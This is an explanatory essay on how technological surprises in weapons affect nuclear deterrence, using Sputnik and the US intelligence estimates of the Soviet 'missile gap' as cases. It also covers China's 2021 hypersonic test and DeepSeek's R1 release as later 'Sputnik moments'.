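# Technological surprises in weapons and their effects on deterrence, from Sputnik to AI-assisted development

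## Deterrence and what counts as a technological surprise

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. It depends on what each side believes about the other's weapons, so a new weapon, or the rumour of one, can unsettle it. Five times from 1957 onwards, an advance in weapons technology, real or imagined, alarmed a nuclear power. The first was the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The second was the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that many Americans feared at the end of the 1950s. The others were the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), one of several warheads on a missile, each aimed at its own target; the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the anti-missile programme that President Reagan announced in 1983; and precision-guided munitions, the bombs, missiles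 and shells that correct their course towards a target. These episodes matter now because artificial intelligence may speed up weapons development, which would give rivals less notice of new weapons.

### Deterrence and its two kinds of stability

In the simplest account of deterrence, a government considering an attack weighs what it would gain against the retaliation it would risk. Let G be the value it puts on the gain, C the damage it would suffer in retaliation, and p the probability that the retaliation comes. Deterrence holds while p × C is greater than G. Nuclear weapons make C so large that deterrence can hold even when p is small. If the attacker values its gain at 10 and the loss of its cities at 1,000, any chance of retaliation above 1 per cent is enough to deter it. These numbers are only illustrative, since no government calculates in such units. A new weapon usually affects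 deterrence by changing how many of the victim's weapons would survive a first strike, which changes p or the attacker's belief about p.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A missile submarine at sea provides it as long as the attacker cannot find the submarine. Fifty missiles that nobody can locate may therefore deter better than a thousand on known, unprotected sites. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's weapons, above all its nuclear forces, rather than its cities. A warhead aimed at a missile silo is a counterforce weapon. As one side's counterforce capability improves, the other can rely less on its second strike, even if the first side does not intend to attack.

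Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Two countries that keep all their bombers on a few open airfields lack it, because whichever attacks first can destroy the other's bombers on the ground. A government that cannot tell whether a nuclear weapon is on its way also has some reason to fire before its own weapons can be destroyed. An article from the US Air Force's Air University mentions the "red lines" that governments have drawn against any action that would leave a nation unable to tell.

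Arms-race stability is a condition in which neither side feels pressed to build more or newer weapons in peacetime. Two countries that match each other's missile orders lack it, even if both are safe from a first strike. The two kinds of stability can change independently. Moving missiles from airfields and silos to submarines may be expensive and lead the rival to do the same, yet give both sides less reason to shoot first. Alarm over a new weapon can likewise start a building programme without making an attack more likely.

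### What makes a new weapon a surprise

US defence and intelligence specialists who met in 2009 to discuss technology surprise found that they had no standard definition of it, according to *Current Technology Surprise Problems*, an account of the meeting by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Later writers agree that whether a weapon is a surprise depends on what people expected of it. The National Academies' *Technology Surprise* (2026), a chapter of a report on Army research, describes surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. In *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, Tracy (2026) adds that a weapon can surprise by outperforming expectations or by falling well short of them. Tracy compared the expected and actual performance of four Russian weapons first used in the war in Ukraine, including the Kinzhal hypersonic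 missile and a glide bomb, and found a mismatch in every case.

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), uses a stricter definition, under which a new capability becomes a strategic surprise when decision-makers do not expect it and it alters the balance of power. One of its examples is the discovery of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. Washington knew that such missiles existed but did not expect Moscow to risk sending them to Cuba, within range of the continental United States. The deployment suddenly changed what Soviet nuclear forces could reach.

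This test is hard to apply to deterrence. Langan Riekhof and Lin also require that a strategic surprise call for a major response, and they concede that this gives policymakers some discretion over what counts as one. A government that overreacts can turn a minor event into a strategic surprise, so the size of its reaction is poor evidence of how far the balance had shifted. The test also does not clearly cover alarms over weapons that did not exist. A definition that fits the nuclear record has to be somewhat wider: a technological surprise is a rival's capability that appears, or that the opponent believes has appeared, sooner, in a different form or in different numbers than the opponent expected.

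The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, gave the 2009 meeting a list of four types, and the 2026 committee adopted it.

| Type | What is unexpected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Breakthrough | A major advance in science or engineering, which is rare | American stealth aircraft, built to evade Soviet radar |
| 2. Revelation | Progress that a rival had kept secret | Soviet production of biological agents, which continued for decades after Moscow had pledged to stop |
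| 3. Timing | Faster progress than anticipated | North Korea's nuclear programme in the 2000s |
| 4. New use | A novel application of available technology | German tank divisions in France in 1940 |

The boundaries are loose. The 2026 committee uses stealth as its example of a breakthrough, but it also notes that American stealth engineers drew on the work of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, so the example is also a case of one country making better use of the other's science. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, fits the list more neatly as a surprise of timing, since it came years earlier than American intelligence had thought likely. Langan Riekhof and Lin count it among the influences that drove the United States towards thermonuclear weapons.

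Much of this literature draws on Michael Handel, who taught strategy at the US Naval War College. His *Technological Surprise in War* (1987) classifies such surprises and describes the conditions for them and ways to achieve or counter them. In several of his wartime cases, the victim's own habits did as much damage as the enemy's secrecy. In 1941, for example, the Germans used a powerful 88 mm anti-aircraft gun against British tanks in North Africa. *Technological Surprise and Resilience in Military Systems* (Kott, 2018) summarises Handel's account: the British remained unaware of the weapon for several months after its first use in battle, and although they had excellent anti-aircraft guns, an inflexible regimental culture kept them from using those guns against German tanks.

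Handel's other well-known case is chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar. German researchers had tested something similar, but their superiors stopped the work for fear that the British would hear of it. The British developed chaff anyway and used it against Germany's air defences. Handel concluded, in a passage the 2026 committee quotes, that "the universal logic of science" leads more than one side to the same important weapons at the same time. He thought it more prudent to assume that the enemy knows as much as one's own side.

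Historians often credit the Prussian victory over Austria at Sadowa in 1866 to the Prussians' breech-loading needle-gun. *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, an essay by the strategist Brodie from the early 1950s, notes that the gun was thirty years old by then and that the Austrians had fought in 1864 beside Prussian troops who carried it, yet failed to adopt it. Efraim Kam, a scholar of surprise attack whose work Finkel (2011) discusses in *Prediction and Intelligence*, distinguishes between not knowing that a weapon exists and failing to grasp what a known weapon can do. The Austrian case is plainly the second kind.

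### Who is surprised, by what, and with how much notice

A public and its government can learn of the same weapon at very different times. Hiroshima revealed to the world what Brodie considered the most important secret about the atomic bomb, that it existed. Soviet leaders already knew, through their own channels and then from American representatives at the Potsdam conference. Four years later, it was the US president who announced the first Soviet test to the public. This gap matters for deterrence because a government that is not surprised may still have to respond to voters and allies who are. Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, makes this point about Sputnik, which experts had anticipated.

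Different parts of a government learn things at different times. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that the surprised party must be a policymaker, and that policymakers can be surprised even after their own experts have warned them. The warning may have come too early, concerned something that seemed improbable, or competed with a more immediate threat. Sometimes leaders ignore a warning because it does not suit their agenda.

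It also matters whether a capability exists or a rival only fears it. Handel covered both cases when he divided deception about capabilities into hiding strength, as the Soviet Union did before 1941, and exaggerating it to deter. According to Finkel, Handel's examples of exaggeration were Hitler and Mussolini in the 1930s and the Soviet "bomber gap" and "missile gap". Fear can also arise with little encouragement from the other side. In 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their agreed written assessment, that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The analysts had reasons to think so, because Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before, practised deception and obstructed inspectors. After the invasion US forces found no such programme.

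A weapon that a rival wrongly believes exists can affect deterrence as much as a real one until the rival learns the truth, because p is a belief. It can prompt the rival to build more weapons, or to attack. But it cannot destroy missiles in their silos, so the side that bluffs gains nothing from it if war comes. Leaders can also deceive themselves about their own strength. Tracy cites work in which Marina Favaro and Heather Williams attribute Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly to a mistaken belief in its own technological supremacy. An attacker who makes that mistake overestimates G and underestimates its own losses.

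The remaining distinction is between strategic warning, which is knowledge that something is coming, and tactical warning, which is knowledge of when. Before the Tet offensive of 1968, American analysts in Vietnam had strategic warning because they saw a Communist build-up, but they did not expect a major attack during the Tet holiday. For new weapons, tactical warning means knowing when a rival can field them. The United States knew that the Soviet Union wanted an atomic bomb but was wrong about the year it would get one. Kim, in *Modern Technology and Military Technological Surprise*, calls this a known surprise, in which the defender foresees the event but prepares too little or runs out of time. In his other category, the defender half notices the danger and then loses sight of it while preparing for something else.

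How much warning is enough depends on how long it takes to respond. Producers of technical intelligence at the 2009 meeting said that most of their resources went into looking about five years ahead, while the procurement cycle for a major new weapon system took about 20 years. On those figures, even an accurate forecast could come too late for a new system to meet the threat.

### From sign to counter-response

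Responses to technological surprise in war follow a fairly regular pattern. Kott describes a side that meets an unexpected weapon, suffers losses and falls back to limit them. It then studies the engagements for weaknesses and tries remedies until one works and the old ratio of capabilities returns. When the Germans introduced an acoustic torpedo in 1943, British engineers rapidly improved a device that ships could tow to make the torpedo explode harmlessly.

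Nuclear rivals cannot learn in this way, since the first engagement would be the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. They have to reason from what they can see in peacetime. Tracy's findings suggest that this limit may matter a good deal. Once armies had used the weapons in Ukraine, commentators stopped describing them as revolutionary or archaic and began to treat them as normal. If a nuclear weapon is never used, a mistaken estimate of it can last until other evidence corrects it.

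The peacetime sequence begins with a sign, which may be a test, a speech, a photograph or a slow accumulation of small changes that nobody finds alarming individually. Often the weapon's owner chooses whether to give one. Brodie saw a constant conflict in this choice, because secrecy delays an enemy's countermeasure but a hidden weapon impresses nobody. He thought that states should rarely display a device that others could easily counter. He allowed an exception when a rival was planning an attack that relied on a special weapon and would lose confidence on learning that a remedy existed, in which case disclosing the remedy is itself a deterrent.

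From the sign, the rival estimates what the weapon can do, how many there will be and how soon. Based on that estimate, it copies the weapon, protects its own forces, finds a countermeasure or does nothing. The weapon and the response together change the balance of forces, which may also change the benefit of striking first. The first side then reacts to the response. Lehman's list of the difficulties in anticipating surprise covers many of these steps, from detecting a change to predicting counter-reactions.

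Planners tend to neglect the later steps. Finkel quotes the Israeli scholar Yehezkel Dror on the common assumption that an enemy's plans stay the same while one's own forces grow, and he sets beside it a remark by the strategist Thomas Schelling about the years after 1957. In Schelling's view the Soviets should have realised that their military needs in the middle 1960s would result in part from their own weapons programmes, and from their own military publicity, in the late 1950s. A boast could thus return years later as an opponent's missiles. This last step, the first side's answer, runs through all five episodes and helps to decide how long any advantage lasts. Each episode also shows one earlier step with particular clarity:

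- Sputnik: the sign, which the whole world could observe.
- The missile gap: the estimate, which analysts had to make of a force they could not see.
- MIRVs: the change in the balance, because one missile could now threaten several.
- The Strategic Defense Initiative: the response, to a defence that nobody had yet built.
- Precision-guided munitions: the change in the balance again, this time through conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces.

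## Sputnik: public alarm at an event the government expected

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit. The satellite was an 84-kilogram aluminium sphere, slightly larger than a basketball, with a radio that sent out a steady beep. By the time Radio Moscow announced the launch, Sputnik had passed over the United States twice without anyone there noticing, according to NASA's *Sputnik Night*. The announcement alarmed much of the American public, which took it as evidence that the Soviet Union now led in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, but the US government had been expecting a Soviet satellite for almost two years.

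### The warnings before the launch

*Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), an article in the CIA's journal, reconstructs the warnings from declassified documents. In the National Intelligence Estimate of December 1955, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could orbit a "relatively uninstrumented vehicle by 1958". Within a month, the CIA's scientific analysts had changed the date to late 1956 or early 1957 if the Soviets made an all-out effort. In the estimate of March 1957, the agencies judged that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite that year and would probably try to be first.

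The exact date was harder to establish. Soviet scientists spoke freely about satellites at conferences, but their remarks conflicted. Leonid Sedov, whom the CIA regarded as the programme's lead scientist, said in 1956 that the satellites might not be ready in time, and analysts could not tell whether he was admitting a difficulty or trying to slow the Americans down. In April 1957 analysts saw preparations for a launch but did not know whether to expect a satellite or a missile test. On 5 July Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, wrote to the Pentagon that there was too little evidence to put a probability on any date. Twelve days later the agency reported a Soviet scientist's remark that the launch would come in September or October. Its last report before the launch, on 30 September, gave the impression that no launch was imminent.

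CIA veterans later disagreed about how good this record was. Eloise Page, who had collected scientific intelligence, recalled that her unit knew the launch window by May 1957 and that a colonel in the analysts' office refused to circulate it because he distrusted anything the Soviets said. Ryan and Keeley found no report from before July that gave such dates. Herbert Scoville, who had headed scientific intelligence, said in 1961 that the agency had "guessed right" but had few hard facts. A 1958 CIA review was more exact than either, noting that the estimates had described what the Soviets could do in 1957 but had never predicted that they would do it. The estimates were still enough to prepare Eisenhower, whose staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, remembered him remarking that he had been worrying about a Soviet satellite for three years or more.

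Few people outside the executive branch shared this knowledge. The CIA had briefed only a handful of senior members of Congress, and Representative William Minshall of Ohio, who was almost certainly not among them, accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch". Secrecy explains only part of the alarm. Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, told a journalist that October that the CIA had kept senior members completely informed. Yet NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air* recounts that Russell declared after the launch that the Russians beyond any doubt had "the ultimate weapon". The estimates he had heard were secret and uncertain, but any voter with a shortwave radio could confirm that the satellite was in orbit, so a senator could hardly treat it as routine.

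### Why the United States did not go first

The American satellite programme began partly to solve a legal problem. The US government wanted reconnaissance satellites, which would have to cross Soviet territory, and nobody had settled whether a country's sovereignty extended into space. NASA's *Korolev and Freedom of Space* describes how, in February 1955, a panel of government advisers proposed launching a small scientific satellite first to establish "freedom of space", the principle that one country's satellites may pass over another. The International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, provided the occasion for the launch.

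According to NASA's *Seeking Government Support for a Satellite Program*, the National Security Council approved a satellite in May 1955 on the conditions that the government stress its peaceful purpose and that the work not delay ballistic missiles. Each of the armed services then proposed a rocket. The Air Force offered its Atlas missile, but lost because the satellite project might have interfered with the missile's development. The Army's Project Orbiter would have used the existing Redstone missile to launch a five-pound satellite with few instruments. The Naval Research Laboratory's Vanguard had much better instruments but needed a new rocket. The committee that chose between them had not seen the paper on the satellite's political value and had been told to treat the project as purely scientific. Any launch before the end of 1958 would meet the scientific aim.

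On those terms Vanguard was a defensible choice, though the vote was close and by some accounts was decided by one member's illness. The committee considered putting the Navy's satellite on the Army's rocket but feared that rivalry between the services would cause delay. According to Ryan and Keeley, Vanguard was expected to be ready a full year later than the Army's rocket. American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* reports that an Army rocket climbed 682 miles in September 1956 with sand in its nose cone, and suggests that its last stage might have been able to reach orbit.

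Sergei Korolev, the engineer in charge of the Soviet programme, thought he was in a close race with the Americans. He received a mistaken report that an American missile test that same month had been a failed satellite launch. His own satellite, which was to weigh more than a ton, was behind schedule, so in January 1957 he proposed launching a much lighter one first. He later moved the launch from 6 October to 4 October in case the Americans used a conference in Washington to announce theirs. Vanguard, the American satellite project, was not close to a surprise launch, and by April 1957 its estimated cost had risen from $20 million to $110 million. Sputnik was therefore launched when it was partly because the Soviets overestimated the American programme.

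Eisenhower had heard the argument for speed many times. Richard Bissell of the CIA urged in 1954 that the United States should be first and "gain the prestige of this achievement". Nelson Rockefeller, then a presidential assistant, called it a race that the country must not lose. In April 1956 Scoville warned of serious damage to American scientific prestige if the Soviets launched a satellite and the United States did not. Eisenhower did not dispute that prestige was at stake, but at a meeting in May 1957 he said that the launch itself would bring it, whatever instruments the satellite carried, and complained that the scientists had "gold-plated" theirs. He was unwilling to spend much on prestige, and he did not want a satellite to expose missile technology or slow the missile programme. He had also seen photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that flew secretly over the Soviet Union, which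 indicated that the Soviets were not far ahead in ICBMs, but he misjudged how a Soviet first would look to people who had not seen them.

### What a satellite revealed about missiles

Sputnik provided evidence about Soviet missiles. A satellite needs a speed of nearly 8 kilometres a second to stay in low orbit, while a warhead fired at a target 10,000 kilometres away needs only about 7.2. A rocket that can orbit a payload can therefore send the same payload between continents. This mattered because Moscow had announced a successful ICBM test in late August, and the CIA had told a congressional committee that it could neither confirm nor deny the claim. Sputnik's rocket was a modified version of that missile, the R-7.

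At his press conference on 9 October, Eisenhower said that satellites and missiles "are related only indirectly in the physical sense", and in the American case not at all (transcript, American Presidency Project). This was a fair description of the American effort, since he had kept Vanguard separate from the missile programme. But it was poor reassurance about the Soviet Union, because Korolev had launched Sputnik on a missile.

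But an ICBM has to do several things that a satellite launcher does not. The first is to carry a warhead, and warheads of the time weighed far more than Sputnik's 84 kilograms. Sputnik II partly eased doubts about whether Soviet rockets could lift that much when it carried a payload of 508 kilograms into orbit on 3 November, and a satellite of 1,330 kilograms followed in May 1958.

Sputnik's launch did not show how close a Soviet warhead could land to its target. On a flight of 10,000 kilometres, an error of one metre per second when the engines cut out moves the point of impact by about 6 kilometres. The same error in a satellite launch raises or lowers the far side of the orbit by 3 or 4 kilometres. Sputnik's orbit ranged from 215 to 939 kilometres above the Earth, and the launch would have been just as successful at other heights. A hydrogen bomb could miss by several kilometres and still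 devastate a large city, but an attack on bomber bases or missile sites required better aim.

A warhead, unlike a satellite, must also survive the heat of falling through the atmosphere at several kilometres a second. Eisenhower addressed this problem on television on 7 November, when he displayed a nose cone that the Army had recovered after a suborbital flight. The nose cone was a sensible exhibit, but it was less striking to the public than the dog the Soviet Union had put in orbit.

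The launch was even weaker evidence of how many missiles the Soviets had or how ready they were. The R-7 had failed three times in a row by the end of July, then succeeded twice. On 4 October its crew began fuelling at 5:45 in the morning, and the rocket lifted off sixteen hours later. Soldiers in a military drill might have worked faster than a crew launching a satellite, but a missile that needs hours of preparation on an open pad can be attacked before it is fired. Lehman notes that the R-7 soon proved a poor ICBM, although it later became the basis of a very successful family of space launchers. *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (Goodpaster, 1957) records Eisenhower's remark that it would be interesting to see how soon the Soviets could move from a first test "to a true operational capability".

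In the autumn of 1957, a Soviet leader considering an attack faced much the same retaliation as before Sputnik, mainly from American bombers. "We can still destroy Russia," Eisenhower told his cabinet. But people could now expect that within some years Soviet missiles would be able to reach American cities quickly and in large numbers. Allies in Europe would then have reason to ask whether the United States would risk those cities to defend them.

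### How the alarm grew

The alarm took several days to build. American Heritage cites Gallup polls in which half of Americans came to believe that the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. By early 1958, more than a third thought Soviet missiles could wipe out most American cities within hours, and one in three expected a third world war by the early 1960s. Historians disagree over what to call this mood. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, as saying that "hysteria" was the only suitable word. *Response to Sputnik*, a chapter of another history of the space agency, calls that too strong and describes the mood as concern and apprehension. The milder description fits the polls better. Many Americans held mistaken beliefs about Soviet strength, but half did not think the Soviets were ahead.

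The administration's attempts to reassure the public made the alarm worse. Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", and one of his advisers dismissed the space race as "an outer-space basketball game". The president could not show his evidence, because revealing the U-2 flights would have meant admitting to violating Soviet airspace. In November, Allen Dulles advised him to disclose that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but he declined. The public, which could hear the satellite, therefore had no way to check the administration's assurances. Lehman adds that the Soviet government was slow to comment on the launch and began to exploit it only after seeing how excited Western audiences were.

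The American response then failed in public. Vanguard's engineers had planned to make their first full attempt at orbit on the seventh test flight, but after two Sputniks the administration presented an earlier test as its response to the Soviet Union. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 347th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that on 5 December John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state and Allen's brother, asked the council to stop announcing launch times in advance. The next day, with television cameras running, the rocket rose about four feet, fell back and exploded.

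### The response of 1958

The first American satellite, Explorer I, reached orbit on 31 January 1958 on an Army rocket. Eisenhower had asked the Pentagon on 8 October to prepare that rocket as a backup, though the order did not reach the Army's missile centre until 8 November. The Army then moved quickly, with little help from new money. According to Lehman, it could do so only because it had decided on its own to keep its launch options open after losing to Vanguard.

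New institutions followed within the year. The Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on 7 February 1958 to sponsor military research. Eisenhower signed the law establishing the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) on 29 July, and the agency opened on 1 October with, by its account, 8,240 staff and a budget of about $340 million. About 8,000 of the staff came from its predecessor, an aeronautics research body that dated from the First World War. The National Defense Education Act of the same year paid for school laboratories, textbooks and student loans, and was among the federal government's first major steps into education. The National Science Foundation's budget rose by 271 per cent in one year.

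Faster missile programmes are harder to credit to Sputnik, because the missiles were already in development. In Senate hearings that opened in late November, Donald Quarles, by then the deputy secretary of defense, said that American rocket programmes had not accelerated since the launch and did not need to. But about three months after the launch, the Pentagon decided to speed up Polaris, a missile designed for submarines. On 22 January 1958, according to the Office of the Historian's *Briefing Note for May 13 NSC Meeting*, the president gave certain missile and space programmes the highest priority.

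Polaris shows how the shock of Sputnik combined with existing work. A new warhead design from the Livermore weapons laboratory made a smaller, solid-fuel missile possible. To save time, shipbuilders cut a half-built attack submarine in two and inserted a section with sixteen missile tubes. The first patrol took place in 1960, and Lehman estimates that a newly designed submarine would not have been ready before about 1965. Political pressure could not have saved those years without the warhead and the half-built hull, but the Navy might have waited for a new submarine if there had been no pressure.

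Sputnik had less influence on other developments that followed it. The United States wanted reconnaissance satellites before 1957, and Americans were already worried about their schools. *Why Johnny Can't Read*, which returned to the bestseller lists after the launch, was published in 1955. Lehman observes that the American nuclear stockpile grew from 5,543 weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967. Sputnik contributed to the climate in which this happened, but the decade also included other crises, a change of president and the dispute over the missile gap.

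Accounts differ on whether the panic was needless or produced useful investment. Stephen Ambrose, Eisenhower's biographer, thought it needless. He called the president's calm "one of his finest hours" and judged that it saved the country untold billions. The military facts support this view, since the Soviet lead that people feared did not exist. The launch also helped Washington with its legal problem, because no government protested when Sputnik crossed its territory. Quarles told Eisenhower on 8 October that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States "a good turn". Lehman regards the early response as badly handled but calls the cumulative response an overwhelming success, and he reports the argument that early embarrassment made it larger and better.

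These judgements conflict less than they appear to. The public was wrong about the danger in 1957, but some of the spending that the alarm prompted would have been justified even on a correct estimate. Polaris is the strongest example, because it strengthened the American second-strike capability whatever the size of the Soviet missile force. Support for science and education was also valuable in itself. The hurried Vanguard launch was a waste, and the rise in military spending came partly at the expense of hospitals and urban development. The shock also made the arms race less stable, because the United States set out to catch up with a Soviet lead that did not exist, and the Soviet Union then had to respond to the American programme.

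### Later "Sputnik moments"

Politicians and commentators have since applied the name to many events. Lehman finds no agreed threshold for it, and his own candidates range from the September 11 attacks to the Stuxnet computer worm. He considers a sudden awareness of a large risk and the lack of an adequate response to be the central features, and a rival must also be willing to exploit the event. He thinks the threshold for shock has risen, since neither China's lunar rover nor Japan's return of samples from an asteroid caused anything like the alarm of 1957.

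China's hypersonic test of 2021 meets these conditions only in part. That summer a Chinese rocket sent a glide vehicle, a manoeuvring craft that flies at more than five times the speed of sound, most of the way round the world. The *Financial Times* broke the story in October and reported that the test had surprised American intelligence. General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called it very close to a Sputnik moment. The order of events was almost the reverse of 1957, because officials with access to secret information were surprised first, by how far Chinese engineers had come, and the public learned of the test from the press. Beijing described the flight as a test of a reusable spacecraft. Unlike Sputnik, it sent out no radio signal that the public could hear, and public concern faded quickly. The effect on deterrence was also limited, because China already had ICBMs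 that could reach the United States, and American missile defences could not have stopped a large attack by them.

The Chinese company DeepSeek came closer to repeating the Sputnik pattern in January 2025, when it released R1, a language model that performed near the level of leading American systems on reasoning tasks. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. As with Sputnik, the evidence was public, since anyone could download the model or try it on a phone. The people most surprised were investors and politicians who had assumed a wide American lead. Specialists had less reason to be surprised, because DeepSeek had published the model on which R1 was built, along with a technical report, a month earlier. The markets were most alarmed by a training cost of under $6 million. That figure came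 from the earlier report and covered only the final training run, not the research and experiments before it. Many readers took it for the cost of the whole project, much as Americans in 1957 had taken one satellite as evidence of a working missile force.

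## The missile gap: estimating a force that could not be seen

Nobody in the West could count Soviet missiles, so the US intelligence agencies had to estimate how many there were. In February 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have between 140 and 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The actual number was four, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a formerly secret CIA history by Parkinson and Potter. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a later CIA study by Bird and Bird, describes the missile gap as a comparison between the missiles the United States planned to build and those analysts thought the Soviets would build.

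### From test flights to a forecast

Analysts could observe test flights better than any other part of the Soviet programme. They tracked missiles by radar and intercepted telemetry, the radio signals that a missile sends back about its performance. On 5 August 1957 a U-2 pilot searching along a railway line in Kazakhstan photographed the ICBM test site at Tyuratam, three weeks before Moscow announced its first successful test. Two years later the Hyland panel, missile experts who advised the CIA, judged that the R-7 weighed about 500,000 pounds and carried a 6,000-pound warhead. Parkinson and Potter report that both figures were right, but the panel's estimate of the thrust was a quarter too low.

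Analysts learned much less from the factories. In 1960 an inter-agency group examined about 50 plants and correctly identified both the plant that developed the engines and the institute near Moscow that built missiles for the test range. But analysts could not tell from a factory's location how many missiles it produced. They also looked for launch sites along the railways, because the R-7 was too large to move easily by road. They could not confirm any operational sites outside the test range.

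Sherman Kent chaired the board that drafted the National Intelligence Estimates. In a briefing note of February 1961, which appears in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), he wrote that the agencies stood "on reasonably firm ground" on testing and performance, but that their evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". They would have preferred to give no numbers for production and deployment, but they gave them because the ICBM was too serious a threat to leave out.

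To estimate the size of the Soviet missile force from its flight tests, analysts first judged how urgently the Soviets were pursuing the programme. In November 1958 the Hyland panel expected 20 to 30 more test flights by the following July. By late August 1959 the Soviets had made only 15 more, for a total of 25, and the panel concluded that they were working at a deliberate pace, not running a crash programme.

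Analysts then tried to work out what force a Soviet planner would want. In the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, approved in February 1960, they calculated that 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 would give Moscow a very good chance of severely damaging the air bases of the American bomber force, the Strategic Air Command. Only a crash programme could produce so many, and they saw no sign of one. Even that force would not have prevented retaliation by airborne bombers, protected missile sites, and ships and submarines at sea. They therefore assumed that Moscow wanted a smaller force, large enough to deter and to make a pre-emptive attack possible. The low end of their range for this smaller force matched the output of one assembly plant, and the high end matched the output of two.

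This reasoning assumed that the Soviets would deploy the R-7 widely. The agencies later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to field only a few and wait for a smaller missile. The R-7 could not hold its fuel for long, and each launch pad needed a great deal of equipment. But the test flights continued, and analysts took them as the strongest evidence that deployment would follow. They also gave some weight to Soviet boasts. Two internal CIA papers from 1959 treated as fact Moscow's claim that it had begun to mass-produce ICBMs.

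### Successive estimates and the dissents

The agencies made their highest estimate first, in December 1957, two months after Sputnik, when they judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The table lists the main later figures. Most come from Parkinson and Potter, but the August 1960 range for mid-1961 is from Bird and Bird, and the September 1961 row is from the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

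| Date of estimate | Mid-1961, main figure | Mid-1963, main figure | Mid-1963, Air Force | Mid-1963, Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 | no separate figure |
| August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 | 250 | no separate figure |
| Later count | 4 | 91 | | |

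The estimate for mid-1960 had been 35 launchers, but the later count for that date was four. In August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that they printed their rival forecasts side by side, with 36 dissenting footnotes.

The Air Force based its high figures on a different view of Soviet aims. Its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, argued in February 1960 that Soviet leaders would not be content with deterrence and were seeking "decisive military superiority". His estimate of 185 for mid-1961 was within the agreed range, and his figures rose above the others only from 1962 onwards. Army and Navy intelligence preferred about 140 for mid-1961, but in June 1961 they estimated that there were only "a few" launchers, which was almost exactly right.

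Bird and Bird observe that the services expected these forecasts to affect their shares of the defence budget. A large Soviet missile force strengthened the case for American bombers and missiles, most of which belonged to the Air Force. That probably explains why the services erred in different directions. The Army and Navy were not impartial either, since low figures suited them, and their forecasts for mid-1963 were also too high. The State Department and the Joint Staff joined the Air Force in favouring the upper end of the range in February 1960. There was too little evidence to keep anyone's preferences from influencing the estimates.

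The American force was small too, but it grew sooner. The United States fielded its first ICBMs in 1959 and had about a dozen at the end of 1960, about 60 a year later and about 200 at the end of 1962. Bird and Bird conclude that the gap favoured the United States by 1961, and probably from 1959. The United States also had far more long-range bombers.

Congress argued less about the evidence than about what the agencies should be estimating. In 1959 Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said that there was no gap, because analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. A week later senators led by Lyndon Johnson questioned Allen Dulles of the CIA about why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles answered that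 the evidence had improved as well. Both yardsticks had serious faults, since the old one ignored the possibility that the Soviets would build less than they could, and the new one required analysts to guess at secret decisions. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief was still asking for an estimate of the largest force the Soviets could have.

John Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. An official of the National Security Agency later defended him in the agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, arguing that he had only repeated what the intelligence agencies believed at the time.

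### Searching for missiles that were not there

After the Senate hearing, Dulles ordered a new review of the evidence. The Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites and had not shared all the material behind it. Between February and April 1960, an interagency group examined about 95 places. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and rated four others as possible. The NSA official joined a second group that met almost daily that summer and autumn and reviewed the suspected sites in more detail, about six a day.

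CIA analysts also used what contractors told them about building missile bases in the United States to estimate that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers. Work on that scale should have left many traces, but the analysts found none.

The Soviets might have built very few missile sites, or they might have built many in places no American camera had covered. The Air Force insisted that they had built many. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official who reviewed the episode in 1968, found that the estimators had decided not to treat a lack of evidence of deployment as evidence that none had occurred.

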